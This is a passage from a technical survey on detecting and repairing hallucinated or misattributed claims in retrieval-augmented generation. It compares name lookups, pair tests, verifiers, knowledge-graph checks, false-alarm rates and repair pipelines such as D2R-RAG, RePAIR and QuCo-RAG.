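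Many of those searches were probably unnecessary, because a true statement fails the check if the corpus always words it differently, for example as "Tarnbrook, which Edith Farrow set up". The analysis covers only hallucinated sentences, so it gives no false-alarm rate for either version of the test.

### Running the pair test on retrieved passages

The same count can run on the retrieved passages instead of the training corpus, which makes it closer to a test of support. If web pages in the training data mention Priya Raman alongside Osmund but no retrieved passage contains her name, the corpus count does not flag the name, but the passage count does. The passages can also come from private documents or cover recent events, which a fixed corpus lacks. This method also doesn't need the corpus index, which takes up about 28 terabytes.

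A zero count in a few passages is much weaker evidence of an error than a zero count in a large corpus. Both versions match exact names, so aliases can cause false alarms. Min and colleagues expect few false alarms with a large corpus because related names usually occur together there in some form, but three short passages may give only one form of each name.

The table shows how a name lookup and a pair test would handle five sentences, assuming the pair test requires both names to appear in the same passage.

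| Sentence in the answer | Supported | Name lookup | Pair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colin Ashby founded Tarnbrook." | No | Passes | Passes |
| "Tarnbrook bought Osmund Holdings." | No | Passes | Passes |
| "Osmund Holdings is based in Leeds." | No | Passes | Flags |
| "The Osmund Group owns Tarnbrook." | Yes | Flags | Flags |
| "Osmund Holdings owns Edith Farrow's old firm." | Yes | Passes | Flags |

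The pair test catches the claim about Leeds because Osmund and Leeds appear only in different passages. It also wrongly flags the last sentence, because its support is split between passages A and B. Multi-hop answers often combine passages, so the test is likely to raise many false alarms on them.

Requiring both names to be in the same sentence would catch the error about Ashby, because "Tarnbrook" is in the first sentence of passage A and "Ashby" is in the second. But it would also flag the supported claim "Ashby was Tarnbrook's first engineer". On 2WikiMultihopQA, shrinking the window in the corpus version from 1,000 tokens to 50 raised the number of searches the pair test triggered from 1.68 to 2.03 per question, and exact match rose from 31.5 to 32.8. No comparable figures exist for windows within retrieved passages.

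A passage may also leave its subject unnamed. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) looks up each triplet's subject and object in its source passage. One example gives a company's net cash as SEK 27.1 billion without naming the company. The lookup correctly flags a triplet with the figure 27.2, but it also flags "The Group" as an invented subject, although it is reasonable to infer that the cash belongs to the group. Storing titles with each passage, as BITEM does, would prevent some of these false alarms.

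### Checking the subject, relation and object together

A triplet check also tests the relation between the names, and it has to take their order into account. Such a check would catch the claims that Ashby founded Tarnbrook and that Tarnbrook bought its owner.

*HalluGraph* (2025) does this for legal documents by turning the source and the answer into graphs of names and the relations between them. One score measures whether the answer's names are in the source, and another measures whether its relations are. The method reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on control tasks and 0.89 on tasks where a model generated legal text. Methods based on semantic similarity stayed near 0.50, in line with Sinha's results. Legal documents have a regular structure that suits this method, so it may do worse on loosely written web pages.

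Relations are harder to compare than names because their wording varies, which is why Min and colleagues left them out. One solution is to allow only relations from a fixed list. The financial-reports paper does this and counts any other relation as a hallucination, so it flags "driven by" even though the phrase is in the source text. A relation on the list would pass even if the source connected the two names in some other way. The test therefore measures whether the extractor kept to the permitted vocabulary, which is useful for building a database but is little help in judging whether the source supports the relation.

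The extractor can also introduce errors. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist of common faults in triplets. Some have the subject and object reversed, as in (Theory of Relativity, developed, Einstein). Others have "he" or "the company" where a name should be, or a whole clause in the relation. If the extractor reverses the subject and object of a correct sentence, the checker will wrongly flag a claim that isn't in the answer.

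Even a well-formed triplet can leave out conditions. The free-trial claim from RT4CHART, that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension, does not fit into one subject, relation and object. The triplet (users, can get, seven-day extension) would match the source even if the answer had left out the requirement that users be new and verified.

### Asking a verifier whether the passage supports the claim

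A verifier takes the claim and the passages as ordinary text, so it can handle aliases, conditions and facts spread over several passages. It can be a small entailment model or a general language model with a prompt.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a prompt for checking medical claims that would suit other subjects too. It tells the verifier model to use only the claim, the passages and the details of their sources. The verifier labels each passage as supporting the complete claim, supporting an opposing claim, not supporting the claim, relevant but insufficient, or mixed. It must also copy a quotation exactly from each passage. A string search can then confirm that the quotation appears in the passage, but deciding whether it supports the claim still depends on the verifier's judgement.

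Under the same prompt, the verifier may not count several reports of one study as independent confirmation. EAEV's stability score has no such rule, so it would count two copies of the same press release as separate support.

Verifiers can make the same mistakes they check for. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) classifies the errors that models make when checking long medical answers against retrieved text. The models sometimes rely on an off-topic passage, overlook a passage that qualifies the evidence they cite, or read "may" as "is". In one example, the verifier made a wrong-subject error by merging passages about unrelated conditions and reasoning that monitoring is recommended for "various medical conditions".

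In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians judged whether the cited evidence supported each of 300 claims, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 91.3%. They disagreed mostly about claims that need a small inference. For example, a source advises against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the answer concludes that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose change. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%, so a repair system using GPT-5.5 as its verifier would sometimes search for evidence that a doctor would consider unnecessary.

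The 300 claims also included a large share that were deliberately fabricated. Unsupported claims are rarer in ordinary answers, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms, as happened with Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier.

### Real evidence about the wrong drug

Wrong-subject errors are especially dangerous in medicine, where similar drugs have similar trials. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) lists misattributed information among the reasons the drug company Novo Nordisk needed a tool to check biomedical answers after a model writes them.

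In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) measured how often models present clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. They call this deceptive grounding because every finding comes from a real document, so the answer can pass checks for hallucination, faithfulness and citations. Across 13 models in a controlled benchmark, the error rate ranged from 8% to 87% under the conditions most likely to provoke it. Medical and biomedical fine-tuning did not help, and models with this training had rates of up to 86.7%.

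The researchers then removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models stopped misattributing evidence, but they did not always decline to answer, and in all the remaining failures they invented evidence. Invented trial results are easier for a checker to catch because, unlike misattributed ones, they match no passage in the retrieved documents.

Caruzzo and colleagues found lower rates in a deployed RAG system. Across 740 drug-disease pairs, deceptive grounding occurred in 7.8% of cases overall and 13.6% of cases for recently approved drugs. The rate may be higher for new drugs because there are fewer documents about them, so a search would return more about older drugs of the same type.

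One likely reason a claim verifier misses these errors is that the claim no longer names the drug when the verifier sees it. Suppose a user asks about drug X, and the answer includes "In the main trial, 62% of patients improved." A passage reporting that result from a trial of drug Y supports the sentence as written, but it does not support "In the main trial of X, 62% of patients improved." A system that splits answers into claims should therefore put the subject back into each claim before checking it.

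Caruzzo and colleagues instead add a separate check of whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. This check had 97.0% precision and 98.7% recall against human labels, after weighting to correct for how they drew the sample. If it did equally well on the 740 deployed cases, it would catch about 57 of the 58 errors and raise about two false alarms. That is far better than the claim verifiers did, probably because the check only has to identify which drug the evidence is about. It would miss an answer that misreported a result for the right drug.

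### Adding a medical knowledge graph

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against both the retrieved passages and a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked entities. The system splits an answer into subject–predicate–object claims, such as (ibuprofen, may cause, GI bleeding). Three small medical models, trained to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts, estimate the probability that the passages support each claim. The system then looks up the claim's subject and object in the graph and scores how plausible the link between them is.

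The paper's main example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The passages do not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious condition linked to aspirin in such children, and the text checker gives the claim a support probability of 0.93. The graph gives it only 0.05. The program combines the two as

combined score = σ(β × logit(text score) + (1 − β) × logit(graph score))

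where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and β is the weight on the text. The combined score is 0.18, which implies a β of about 0.26, and the system rejects the claim.

This check tests correctness as well as support. The graph can show that a claim is dangerous even when the passages seem to support it, but the result depends on facts that were never in the prompt. A repair system should record which source produced the flag, because rereading the passages will not resolve a conflict with the graph.

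Gaps in the graph can also cause claims to be wrongly marked as contradicted. Ji and colleagues compared a graph that covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in their claims with one that covered 94.2%. For answers by Meditron3-8B, 14.6% of claims were marked as contradicted using text alone, 27.3% with the smaller graph and 13.5% with the larger. They attribute the difference to coverage, but coverage can't fully explain it, because the smaller graph cut the share from 20.7% to 10.4% for Med-Qwen2-7B.

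To limit the damage, the system uses the larger graph only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3, which happened for 12.3% of the claims it could link to the graph. The graph helped most with specific medical relations. When it changed a verdict about a drug's side effects, the change was right 72% of the time, but it also worsened the verdicts on 23% of general lifestyle claims.

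Human annotators agreed with the combined verdicts 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdicts 63.4%. The paper reports these figures for claims on which the two methods disagreed about whether the evidence supports the claim. But with only two possible verdicts, an annotator must agree with exactly one method on each of these claims, so the figures should add up to 100%. They probably cover a wider set of claims, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

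### The cost of reading every claim

Once the names have been extracted, looking them up and counting pairs in a few passages takes almost no computing time. Verifiers take much more. Ji and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 took about 2.1 seconds and $0.02 per claim, while their small models took 0.3 seconds and $0.0004. An answer with 18 claims, about the average for the GDPR answers in Das and colleagues' study, would therefore take 38 seconds and $0.36 to check with GPT-4.1, or about 5 seconds and less than a cent with the small models. Checking claims in parallel would shorten the wait but not lower the price.

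The small models are less reliable, however. They matched GPT-4.1's labels 87.4% of the time, but much of that agreement came from claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Their F1 was 95.0% on those claims, 52.8% on supported claims and 41.3% on contradicted ones. A system that relies on them to find sentences to correct will miss many or raise many false alarms.

It isn't safe to skip the verifier for claims that pass a name lookup, because a claim can state the wrong relation between names that all appear in the evidence. Claims that fail the lookup need reading too, since some fail only because they use an alias the lookup doesn't recognize. A system with a limited budget could instead run the small verifier on every claim and use the stronger one only where a wrong subject or relation would do the most harm, such as in claims about doses, legal duties or who owns a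 company.

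## Deciding what a flag calls for

The right response to a flag depends on its cause, which the flag alone doesn't show. The checker may be wrong, the model may have misread a passage, the search may have missed the right page, or the collection may not contain the fact. Deleting a sound claim loses information, and searching again for a fact that a retrieved passage already contains wastes time.

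The table applies this to the Tarnbrook example, with one new claim about a matter that no document in the collection mentions.

| Cause | Flagged claim | Observable signs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | "The Osmund Group owns Tarnbrook." | A passage states the fact under another name, or several passages state it between them | Keep the text |
| Misread evidence | "Colin Ashby founded Tarnbrook." | A passage gives a different answer to the same question | Correct it from that passage |
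| Gap in retrieval | "Martin Hale runs the parent company." | No passage covers the fact, but a new search finds one that does | Correct it from the new passage |
| Fact not in the collection | "Tarnbrook first made a profit in 1991." | No passage covers the fact, and new searches find nothing | Delete the claim or say that the answer is unknown |

### Working through the decision

A gap in retrieval and a missing fact look the same until the system has searched again, so the order of the steps matters:

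1. Compare the claim with all the passages together, after resolving aliases and restoring the claim's subject. If they support it, keep it.
2. Turn the claim into an open question, such as "Who founded Tarnbrook?", and look for the answer in the passages. If they give a different one, correct the claim without searching.
3. If the passages don't answer the question, search for the missing fact.
4. If the search finds nothing usable, delete the claim or tell the reader that the documents don't cover it.

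RT4CHART's three labels fit the first three steps, which are to keep "entailed" claims, correct "contradicted" ones and search for "baseless" ones. But the labels are not reliable enough to follow without checking. Yu and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o mini as judge, the system caught 40.9% of the answers that contradicted their source, and 62.9% of the answers it reported as contradictory really were. A repair system should therefore keep the original passages available while it searches, because they may already contain the correct name.

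*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for whole answers, using two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved text contains what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether that text supports the answer. Low context recall means retrieval failed, regardless of the faithfulness score. Adequate recall with low faithfulness means the model failed. If both are adequate but the answer was still marked wrong, the judge or the reference answer is probably wrong, and a person should check. In a live system, both scores come from a judge model, so its errors can make them wrong.

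A system has to look beyond the passages it first retrieved to check whether later searches could have found a missing fact. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, does this for evaluation by checking each claim against the retrieved passages, then searching the whole knowledge base for that claim. If only the second check supports the claim, this suggests that the original retrieval missed the evidence. If neither does, this suggests that the knowledge base lacks the fact, though the second search may also have missed it.

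How often each cause occurs depends on the system. *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (2025) attributes 51% of the wrong answers it analyzed to a lack of evidence in both the passages and the model's own knowledge, and another 14% to reasoning errors, where the model had the relevant information but failed to give the answer. Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that larger models such as GPT-4o did very well when the passages held the answer but often answered wrongly when they did not. Smaller models often invented answers or declined even with enough evidence. A flag is therefore more likely to call for a search if the answer came from a larger model, and for rereading the passages if it came from a smaller one.

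For misread evidence, it also helps to know whether the model ignored the passage or picked the wrong name from it. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) tests this by asking the same question with and without the passages. If the model gives the same wrong answer both times, the paper attributes the error to the model's memory. If adding the passages changes the answer to a wrong one that appears in them, the paper attributes the error to the passages. Errors from memory made up about 42% of all errors on MuSiQue (13.6 of 32.1 percentage points) and 54% on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions (16.4 of 30.5). After an error from memory, showing the model the same passages again may not be enough, so the repair prompt should quote the sentence that conflicts with its answer.

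### How often the flag is wrong

Checking for false alarms comes first because they can easily outnumber real errors. The table shows how the verifier in Mulakkayala and colleagues' study performed on 6,921 claims, of which annotators marked 1,206 as unsupported. The verifier estimates the probability that the source supports a claim and flags the claim if that probability is below the threshold, so a higher threshold produces more flags. The last column is calculated from the same error rates, as explained below.

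| Threshold | Flags | Right | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Precision if 5% of claims are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 1,098 | 46% | 79% | 18% |
| 0.40 | 2,497 | 1,025 | 1,472 | 41% | 85% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 40% | 86% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 2,859 | 1,059 | 1,800 | 37% | 88% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 33% | 91% | 11% |

The researchers fixed the threshold at 0.50 in advance. Lowering it to 0.10 would have avoided 451 false alarms but missed 83 more errors, and most flags would still have been wrong.

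A single threshold also affects tasks differently. At 0.50, the verifier sent 49.6% of claims in question-answering responses to repair, compared with 34.3% of claims in summaries. Its median support probability was 0.562 for question answering and 0.971 for summaries, so a separate threshold for each task seems sensible, though the study did not test this. *LEMON* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, to label unsupported text. The model mostly erred by flagging too much, especially in question answering and descriptions of structured data, where answers tend to be lists.

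These false alarms led to unnecessary edits. According to the abstract of Mulakkayala and colleagues' paper, the pipeline edited 83.5% of answers annotated as clean, but that percentage covers only the 176 clean answers that an earlier detector had flagged. The other 1,581 clean answers in the test set never reached the repair stage, so the pipeline edited about 147 of 1,757 clean answers, or 8.4%. When deletion was the only repair, the edited answers lost an average of 2.7 claims each. Some of the edits may have removed real errors that the annotators missed, but the number can't be determined from the study.

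#### When unsupported claims are rare

The 40% precision also depends on how common errors are. About 17% of the claims in the table were unsupported, because they came from answers the detector had already picked out as suspicious. Many systems have lower error rates. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful to the source. In Das and colleagues' legal study, the best system's rate was 1.5% of claims.

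Suppose that 5% of claims are unsupported and the verifier's error rates stay the same. At the 0.50 threshold, it catches 85.8% of unsupported claims and flags 27.1% of sound ones (1,549 of 5,715). Out of 1,000 claims:

- 50 are unsupported, and the verifier flags 43 of them.
- 950 are sound, and it flags 257 of them.
- It raises 300 flags in total, of which 43, or about one in seven, are right.

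An 18-claim answer would get five or six flags, and on average fewer than one of them would be right. A system that deleted every flagged claim would remove six sound claims for each faulty one. At an error rate of 1.5%, only about one flag in 22 would be right.

RAGTruth's incomplete labels make the verifier look worse than it is, but correcting for them would not change the conclusion. Even if half of the 1,549 apparent false alarms were real errors, fewer than one in four flags would be correct at a 5% error rate.

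### Checking the flags again

The way to reduce false alarms with the least computation is to check only the flagged claims a second time and act on those that fail again. If the second checker had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 37 of the 43 real errors and 70 of the 257 false alarms. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 14% to 35%, and the share of errors caught would fall from 86% to 74%. A system that searched once for each remaining flag would run about three searches per real error caught, instead of seven.

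However, two checkers rarely make independent mistakes. If the second repeated two-thirds of the first's false alarms, only about 18% of the remaining flags would be right, which is hardly better than before. A second run of the same model is especially likely to repeat its false alarms.

RT4CHART checks each claim against short stretches of the source, then has the same judge check it against the whole text. The second pass raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% on RAGTruth++ and from 88.1% to 92.0% on the larger re-annotated set, but precision fell slightly on both. It rechecks every claim, including those the judge first accepted, so it can add flags as well as remove them. To reduce false alarms, a system should recheck only the flagged claims.

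People who label this kind of data share some mistakes too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were about 77% accurate after training, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, two annotators who agreed would be right at least 92% of the time (0.77² ÷ (0.77² + 0.23²)).

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for rechecking only flagged claims. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label claims as true, false or unverifiable. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its other labels only about 40%. The researchers therefore reviewed only the claims labelled false or unverifiable, which raised overall accuracy from 78%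 to 91% on answers by one Llama model.

Mulakkayala and colleagues' pipeline also combines two different checks, with the verifier checking only answers that the detector has flagged. If the verifier had run on every answer and edited clean ones at the same rate, it would have changed about 1,470 clean answers instead of 147. The true figure would probably be lower, because the detector had selected the clean answers that looked most suspicious. However, the pipeline never repairs the faulty answers that the detector misses.

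A second check should therefore use a different method from the first. An alias list can clear the flag on "Osmund Group" without any model, and a verifier from another model family may not make the same mistakes as the first. Any remaining doubt should affect which repair the system tries. A search prompted by a false alarm takes some time but may find text that confirms the claim. Deletion removes the claim immediately, so the system should delete only after the search has failed.

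### D2R-RAG: diagnosing the failure before choosing a repair

Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints*, built a system called D2R-RAG that diagnoses a failure and then learns which repair to apply. It needs no access to the generator's internals, so it works with commercial models. The diagnosis applies these rules in order:

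1. If a relation in the answer conflicts with a knowledge graph, the failure is a wrong predicate.
2. If the retrieved passages neither entail nor contradict the query, the failure is insufficient evidence.
3. If the passages do not entail the answer, the failure is a wrong response.
4. In fact-checking tasks, if the predicted verdict does not fit the evidence, the failure is a label–evidence mismatch.

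These types roughly separate misread evidence from gaps in retrieval, but none of them covers a fact missing from the collection. In fact-checking tasks, the system does return "Unverified" when the evidence is insufficient.

The system then chooses one repair and reruns the whole pipeline once. It can reword the query, rerank the passages with a more accurate model, retrieve more or fewer passages, switch between keyword and embedding search, or refresh the index. It treats the choice as a contextual bandit problem, in which a program learns from trial and error which action pays best in each situation. Its main method, LinUCB, picks the repair with the highest value of

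x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The vector x describes the case, including the query, the failure type and the remaining budget. The first term is the reward the system predicts for the repair, using weights θ learned from earlier cases. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the matrix A records more uses of that repair in similar cases. The constant α, set to 2, controls how much the system experiments.

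After each repair, the reward is

¼(N + K + 2E) × (1 − L/3) × (1 − V/6)

N is 1 if the diagnosis now finds no failure, K is 1 if the answer agrees with the knowledge graph, and E is 1 if the passages entail the answer. L is the time used in seconds and V is the extra graphics memory in megabytes. The reward is zero if the repair exceeds either limit, 3 seconds or 6 MB. A repair that passes every check in 1.5 seconds with 1.2 MB earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and one that takes 0.6 seconds with the same memory earns 0.64. The reward never uses the correct answer, so the system can train on live questions, but it may also learn repairs that satisfy a faulty checker.

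The researchers tested D2R-RAG with GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA and FEVER, a set of claims to verify against Wikipedia. They compared it with a single pass and with two fixed strategies that ignore the diagnosis. They also tried Thompson sampling, a simpler way of choosing the repair that they describe as context-free, meaning it ignores the failure type.

| Method | FEVER accuracy (%) | HotpotQA exact match (%) | HotpotQA faithfulness (%) | HotpotQA time (s) |
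|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 56.3 | 36.2 | 68.6 | 1.52 |
| Always reword the query | 56.7 | 39.8 | 74.7 | 1.60 |
| Always retrieve 20 passages | 61.8 | 40.6 | 70.7 | 1.52 |
| D2R-RAG with LinUCB | 60.8 | 39.8 | 69.9 | 3.41 |
| D2R-RAG with Thompson sampling | 61.5 | 40.4 | 71.5 | 2.37 |

D2R-RAG improved on a single pass, but so did retrieving 20 passages every time, which was slightly more accurate on both datasets and took less than half as long as LinUCB on HotpotQA. The differences in accuracy are tiny, since the paper's breakdown covers 500 HotpotQA questions and 40.6% and 39.8% differ by four answers. The results therefore don't show that choosing a repair by failure type is better than always retrieving more. Thompson sampling also did slightly better than LinUCB, which suggests that knowing the failure type added little, but this is uncertain because the paper also reports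 that both methods matched repairs to failure types in the same way.

Weak diagnostic signals may explain the result. In the LinUCB runs on HotpotQA, the knowledge graph had nothing to compare with the answer in 330 of 500 cases and conflicted with it in only 25. On FEVER, there were no conflicts in 1,000 cases. The passages entailed 229 of the 301 wrong HotpotQA answers, so the entailment check would have accepted most of them. The test for insufficient evidence also suits HotpotQA poorly because its queries are questions, which make no claims to contradict. The system still classed 166 of them as contradicted by the passages.

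### RePAIR: choosing a repair without naming the error

Sorting errors into types is a common approach. For example, *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a taxonomy with advice for each type and an automatic classifier. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation without Taxonomy-based Error Categorization* (Zhang, Peng and Weng, 2026) argues that a system can do without this step, because classifiers often mistake the cause of an error, which leads to the wrong repair.

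In their example, a user asks which act governs banking companies in India. The retrieved passages include the Banking Regulation Act of 1949, but the model fails to name it. The right repair is to answer again from the same passages. If a classifier mislabels the error as a search failure, it triggers a new query and another search before the model answers again.

Their system, RePAIR, takes the question, the passages, the first answer and a judge model's estimate of whether that answer is correct. It then writes a plan using five operations: rewrite the query, split it into smaller questions, retrieve, refine a document and generate an answer. The researchers ran several plans on each question, scored the resulting answers against the reference, and trained RePAIR to favor the plans that scored higher. In the first phase of training, the input also included whether the original answer was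 actually correct and the faulty reasoning behind it. The second phase left both out, as in real use.

The main comparison is with RAG-Critic, which sorts errors into a hierarchy of types before planning. The scores are F1 for word overlap between the answer and the reference.

| Method | Natural Questions (single facts) | 2WikiMultihopQA | Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
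| Standard RAG | 38.3 | 30.1 | 10.2 | 26.2 |
| RAG-Critic | 42.0 | 33.1 | 11.6 | 28.9 |
| RePAIR | 40.3 | 34.5 | 15.3 | 30.0 |

The paper states that RePAIR did best on Natural Questions, but in the paper's results RAG-Critic scored 1.7 points higher. On the two question-answering sets together, the systems are practically tied, at 37.4 for RePAIR and 37.6 for RAG-Critic. RePAIR's higher average comes from the dialogue set, where it ran only seven searches and did nothing else except generate the answer, so its gain there probably has little to do with finding missing evidence.

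RePAIR's stronger result is that it needs fewer searches. Training without error types cut the number of retrievals from 1,563 to 491 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 310 to 138 on Natural Questions. But unlike D2R-RAG, RePAIR requires training on thousands of questions with known answers, which a company with its own documents may not have.

Neither study shows that a detailed diagnosis improves repair, though *Doctor-RAG* (2026) reports smaller gains when it dropped its error types. RePAIR still decides whether to search or answer again from the same passages, but doesn't name the reason. That basic choice seems worth making explicitly because a person can then inspect it, while finer categories need more evidence.

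A test of a more detailed scheme gave a similar result. *RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) sorts failures into 23 types and proposes a repair for a developer to approve. On 100 questions about invented companies, with three search methods, only three of the types occurred: irrelevant passages, passages covering only part of the question, and relevant passages that the model did not use properly.

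Most of the saving came from removing cases that needed no repair. A simple scan of quality scores flagged 74 to 89 cases per search method, and RECTIFY reduced these to between 5 and 16. However, its filters relied on known correct answers and on labels marking unanswerable questions, so a live system cannot be expected to achieve the same reduction.

RECTIFY also lets the developer try a repair on the affected cases before adopting it. Reranking improved all seven cases with irrelevant passages. Retrieving six passages instead of three improved five of the eight cases with partial coverage but left two unchanged and made one worse, so even a repair that suits the diagnosis needs checking afterwards.

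### A true name that no passage supports

Priya Raman runs Osmund, but the first search found no page that supports this. Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported claim is an error. Yu and colleagues count it as one because they treat the retrieved text as the only authority. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a true statement is not a hallucination just because the search missed its source.

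Ding and colleagues put these claims in a separate category, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. In one example, the golfer Jack Nicklaus wins a green jacket in the article and the Masters Tournament in the summary, which follows only if the reader knows that the jacket is the tournament's prize. About 9% of sentences fell into this category on average across the models they tested, so a strict checker would flag many harmless explanations.

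Fadeeva and colleagues' method, FRANQ, estimates whether a claim is true by treating supported and unsupported claims separately:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

For long answers, it estimates the last term by removing the passages from the prompt and measuring the probability the model still assigns to the claim's words. As an invented example, suppose "Priya Raman runs the parent company" has a 10% chance of being supported, a 90% chance of being true if it is supported, and an 80% chance of being true if it isn't. The result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81. If the claim named Martin Hale instead and the last term fell to 20%, with the other numbers unchanged, the result would be 0.27.

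FRANQ generally did better than the alternatives, but not well enough to decide by itself which names to keep. On long answers by four small models, the main version's average precision in finding false claims was only 0.08 to 0.17, where 1 is perfect. The test prompt was also unusual because it asked models to draw equally on the passages and their own knowledge. FRANQ might give a high probability of being true to association errors like those in Cheang and colleagues' study, possibly including the name of a former chief executive.

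A new search is safer than relying on the model's confidence. If the search finds a page naming Raman, the answer can keep the name and cite the page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls such a citation post-rationalised, because the model had its answer before it found a document to support it. The reader can still verify the fact, but a system that looks only for supporting pages may miss a newer one that names someone else.

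If the search fails, the best choice depends on what the answer is for. An assistant that explains a company's subscription terms should say that the documents don't cover the point, even if the model's guess is right. The same applies to a dose or a legal deadline, where a mistake could do serious harm. But a general search assistant could keep the link between the green jacket and the Masters, which is stable and easy to check. It should be stricter about Raman, whose name could be out of date. If it keeps her name at all, it should tell the reader that the name did not come from the retrieved documents.

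## Writing the new search query

The new query should target the missing fact and leave out the suspect name. The table compares four possible queries for the flagged claim "Martin Hale runs the parent company".

| Query | Source of the words | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Martin Hale runs the parent company" | The flagged sentence | Pages about people called Martin Hale |
| "Who runs the parent company?" | The claim, turned into a question | Pages about parent companies in general |
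| The user's question, unchanged | The user | The same three passages as before |
| "Osmund Holdings chief executive" | A name from passage B and the missing relation | The page that names Priya Raman |

### Queries that contain the made-up name

The first query in the table is contaminated, meaning it contains a name the model made up. BM25 gives rare words more weight than common ones, so an unusual name can outweigh the rest of the query. If the collection has a page about an unrelated Martin Hale, the search will probably return it. The model then reads that page just before it rewrites the sentence, and a later name lookup would accept the name because it now appears in the passages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly while answering, warns that an invented claim can spread and gain strength this way.

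Early systems were prone to contaminated queries because they searched with the model's own draft. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) introduced FLARE, in which the model drafts its next sentence. If the draft contains words the model gave a low probability, one version of FLARE searches with the draft and then writes the sentence again. The draft indicates what information the next sentence needs, but any invented name in it becomes part of the query.

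### The mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*

Min and colleagues compared five systems on their question about this film. The correct director is Xawery Żuławski, and his mother is Małgorzata Braunek.

| System | Director and mother in the draft | Search query | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Igor Maslennikov, Natalia Maslennikova | None | Natalia Maslennikova |
| One search at the start | Xawery Żuławski, no mother found | The original question | Unknown |
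| FLARE | Igor Maslennikov, Svetlana | "Igor Maslennikov" | Unknown |
| DRAGIN | Igor Maslennikov, Natalia Maslennikova | "Igor Maslennikov mother" | Natalia Maslennikova |
| QuCo-RAG | Xawery Żuławski, Anna Żuławski | The original question, then "Xawery Żuławski mother" | Małgorzata Braunek |

FLARE's query was the wrong director's name, and it retrieved irrelevant documents. DRAGIN, a 2024 system that uses the model's uncertainty and attention to decide when to search, detected high uncertainty at the word "Natalia" but low uncertainty at the director's name. It therefore searched for the wrong director's mother and kept its original answer.

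DRAGIN's query and QuCo-RAG's second query are both a person's name followed by "mother", but they name different people. QuCo-RAG had the right director because it searched with the original question before the model wrote anything. It does this when the names in a question are rare in the training corpus (fewer than 1,000 occurrences on average). After the pair test flagged Anna Żuławski, the program searched for the triplet's head and relation, leaving out her name.

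### Which name to keep

Always keeping the head suits QuCo-RAG partly because the example sentences in its prompt start with what is already known, such as a film, and end with the new fact, such as its director. Ordinary answers do not always follow that order. For example, "Colin Ashby founded Tarnbrook" becomes (Colin Ashby, founded, Tarnbrook), and the rule would turn it into the query "Colin Ashby founded", which keeps the doubtful name and drops the reliable one. It is safer to drop the unsupported name and combine the relation with whichever name the question or a passage supplies, which gives "Tarnbrook founder".

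This rule still fails if the name it keeps is wrong, because the search may then return solid evidence about the wrong person. A repair system should work through the hops in order and check each result before using it in the next query. If the evidence does not support the director's name, the next query should be "Polish-Russian War director", and the system should search for his mother only after it has confirmed who he is.

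Some wrong names will still get through because either the pair test or the passages can be wrong. An answer may also give the mother's name without naming the director. The system then can't tell which director the model used, so it should start again from the film.

### QuCo-RAG's answer scores

Min and colleagues tested the whole system on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, retrieving three Wikipedia documents per query with BM25. The table gives exact-match scores. ETC is a later method that searches when the model's uncertainty is trending upward.

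| Method | OLMo-2-13B, 2WikiMultihopQA | OLMo-2-13B, HotpotQA | GPT-5-chat, 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5-chat, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.5 | 24.4 | 50.1 | 37.7 |
| One search with the question | 28.9 | 29.7 | 51.0 | 42.9 |
| A search after every sentence | 28.8 | 14.6 | 47.3 | 19.0 |
| FLARE | 26.2 | 15.3 | – | – |
| DRAGIN | 28.5 | 19.5 | – | – |
| ETC | 29.7 | 29.3 | – | – |
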